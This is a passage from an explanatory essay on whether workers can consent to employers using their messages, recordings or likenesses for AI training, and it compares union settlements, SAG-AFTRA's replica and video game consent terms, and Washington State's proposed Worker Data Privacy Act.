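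A flight attendant who still wanted every message she had written kept out of Google's models seems to have had no way to insist on it. Her union said in August that she did not consent, but in November it stopped objecting on her behalf. The union may well have been right to settle, since it could have lost in court and got nothing. But the agreement limited the harm of using her data without letting her choose whether Google used it.

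Removing names may not fully protect her either. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy start-up, told Smalley that someone always finds a way to connect the data points when a dataset is copied or breached.

### A contract that leaves the choice to the individual

A union can instead negotiate the terms on which an employer may ask for consent, and let each member decide whether to give it. SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen actors and other performers, took this approach after a 118-day strike in 2023 that was partly about AI.

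The contract that ended the strike covered digital replicas, computer-generated versions of an actor's face, body or voice. A studio that wanted to scan an actor had to give her 48 hours' notice, or tell her when it hired her if the scan was less than 48 hours away. It needed her consent to a "reasonably specific" description of the use. If the consent clause was in her employment contract, she had to sign or initial it separately. The studio had to pay her for the time she spent being scanned and, if it then used the replica for her scenes, for the days she would have worked. It needed her consent again to use the replica in another film.

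xAI's tutors got none of this when the company asked for a perpetual licence to their faces. A tutor with an actor's terms could have agreed to help Grok's avatars smile convincingly without also agreeing to whatever xAI thought of next.

This kind of clause largely resolves the worry about outvoted members. About 78% of those who voted approved the contract, on a turnout of under 40%, so more than a fifth of the voters were bound by a deal they had opposed. But the deal only set minimum terms for consent, so an actor who voted against it could still refuse to let a studio make a replica of her.

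Critics in the union pointed out that a studio could decline to hire an actor who wouldn't agree to a replica. A star could probably refuse and still get the part, but an actor seeking a minor role probably couldn't. On Olsaretti's account, the actor seeking a minor role may have no acceptable alternative to agreeing, however carefully the studio words the consent form.

An office union could ask for more. A film may need a replica, for example to make an actor look thirty years younger, but Niamh's company can employ her to write code without having her face in a test set. Her union could therefore demand that the company never base hiring, promotion or dismissal on a refusal to supply such data. It would also need a way to check that the company complies, such as having an outsider keep the names.

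SAG-AFTRA's 2025 video game contract lets performers suspend their consent to the generation of new material during a strike, so a company can't keep making a game with striking performers' voices. Engineers whose recordings train a coding agent might want a similar protection. But withdrawing one person's contribution from an agent trained on a thousand people's work is much harder than stopping the use of a replica of one voice, so their union would have to negotiate over the agent as a whole.

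### Washington's proposed ban

Only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and few of those work for AI companies. Non-union employees can still organise petitions, which federal law generally protects, but their employer doesn't have to bargain with them. Even a unionised employer can usually impose its final offer once talks reach a genuine deadlock, whereas a German employer would have to go to the conciliation board.

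A statute can cover all workers. Washington State's proposed Worker Data Privacy Act would restrict employers from selling or transferring data collected from their workers for AI training. Wilkins says the bill aims to effectively bar companies from reusing emails and Slack messages to train their own models or anyone else's. It would ban the sale of even de-identified records, which would rule out a deal like the one Spirit's unions accepted.

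Mary Fosse, the legislator who compared workers' messages to scrap metal, is sponsoring the bill. The Washington State Labor Council also supports it, and its secretary-treasurer, Cherika Carter, said the law should protect "every worker, whether they have a union or not". In early December 2026 the bill was still a proposal, and the legislature was not due to meet until January.

Organised opposition to this bill hasn't attracted much attention yet, but the fate of two related bills suggests that opposition will come. One, which would have made public employers bargain over AI that affects wages or performance evaluations, passed the House in 2025, mostly with Democratic votes, and then stalled in the Senate. Business groups and city officials said it would give workers too much power over managers, according to the Washington State Standard's *AI bargaining bill returns as Washington lawmakers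 weigh new rules*. The other, on electronic monitoring by private employers, did not pass the House in 2025 and returned in 2026, according to Williams Kastner's *Washington advances bills regulating employer use of AI and electronic monitoring*.

One argument for a ban is that if employers can sell worker data, they "will be encouraged to collect as much data as possible" and keep it indefinitely, as EPIC put it in a brief quoted by The Seattle Times' *Companies are selling worker data to train AI*. Asking workers for consent at the time of the sale would be too late to prevent that. The argument is plausible, though employers would also have to weigh the cost of storing years of chats and the risk of a leak.

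A flat ban would also stop people who want to take part. An engineer might happily sell a month of her screen recordings for €5,000, and a ban would deny her the money to give her a protection she didn't ask for. The charge of paternalism is stronger against a ban than against the GDPR's limits on consent, because the GDPR lets her employer rely on her agreement if it makes refusing safe.

Part of the reply is that her decision affects other people. If the ban prevents a bargain in which 1,000 engineers each gain €1,000 and lose €2,000, it protects her as well as them. Minimum wage laws work similarly, by stopping people from accepting terms that would worsen everyone else's. But this argument holds only if the losses exceed the gains. If the agent made the engineers more valuable instead of replacing them, the ban would leave them all worse off.

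The other part of the reply is that her recordings, like those at Meta, would include messages from people who never agreed to anything. That is a good reason to ban the sale of ordinary work messages, but a much weaker reason to ban her from recording a new demonstration, for pay, with invented customers on the screen. A law could ban the sale of work messages and allow paid demonstrations under terms like the actors'. An employer would then have to plan and pay for recordings instead of selling an archive of messages that people had written for one another.
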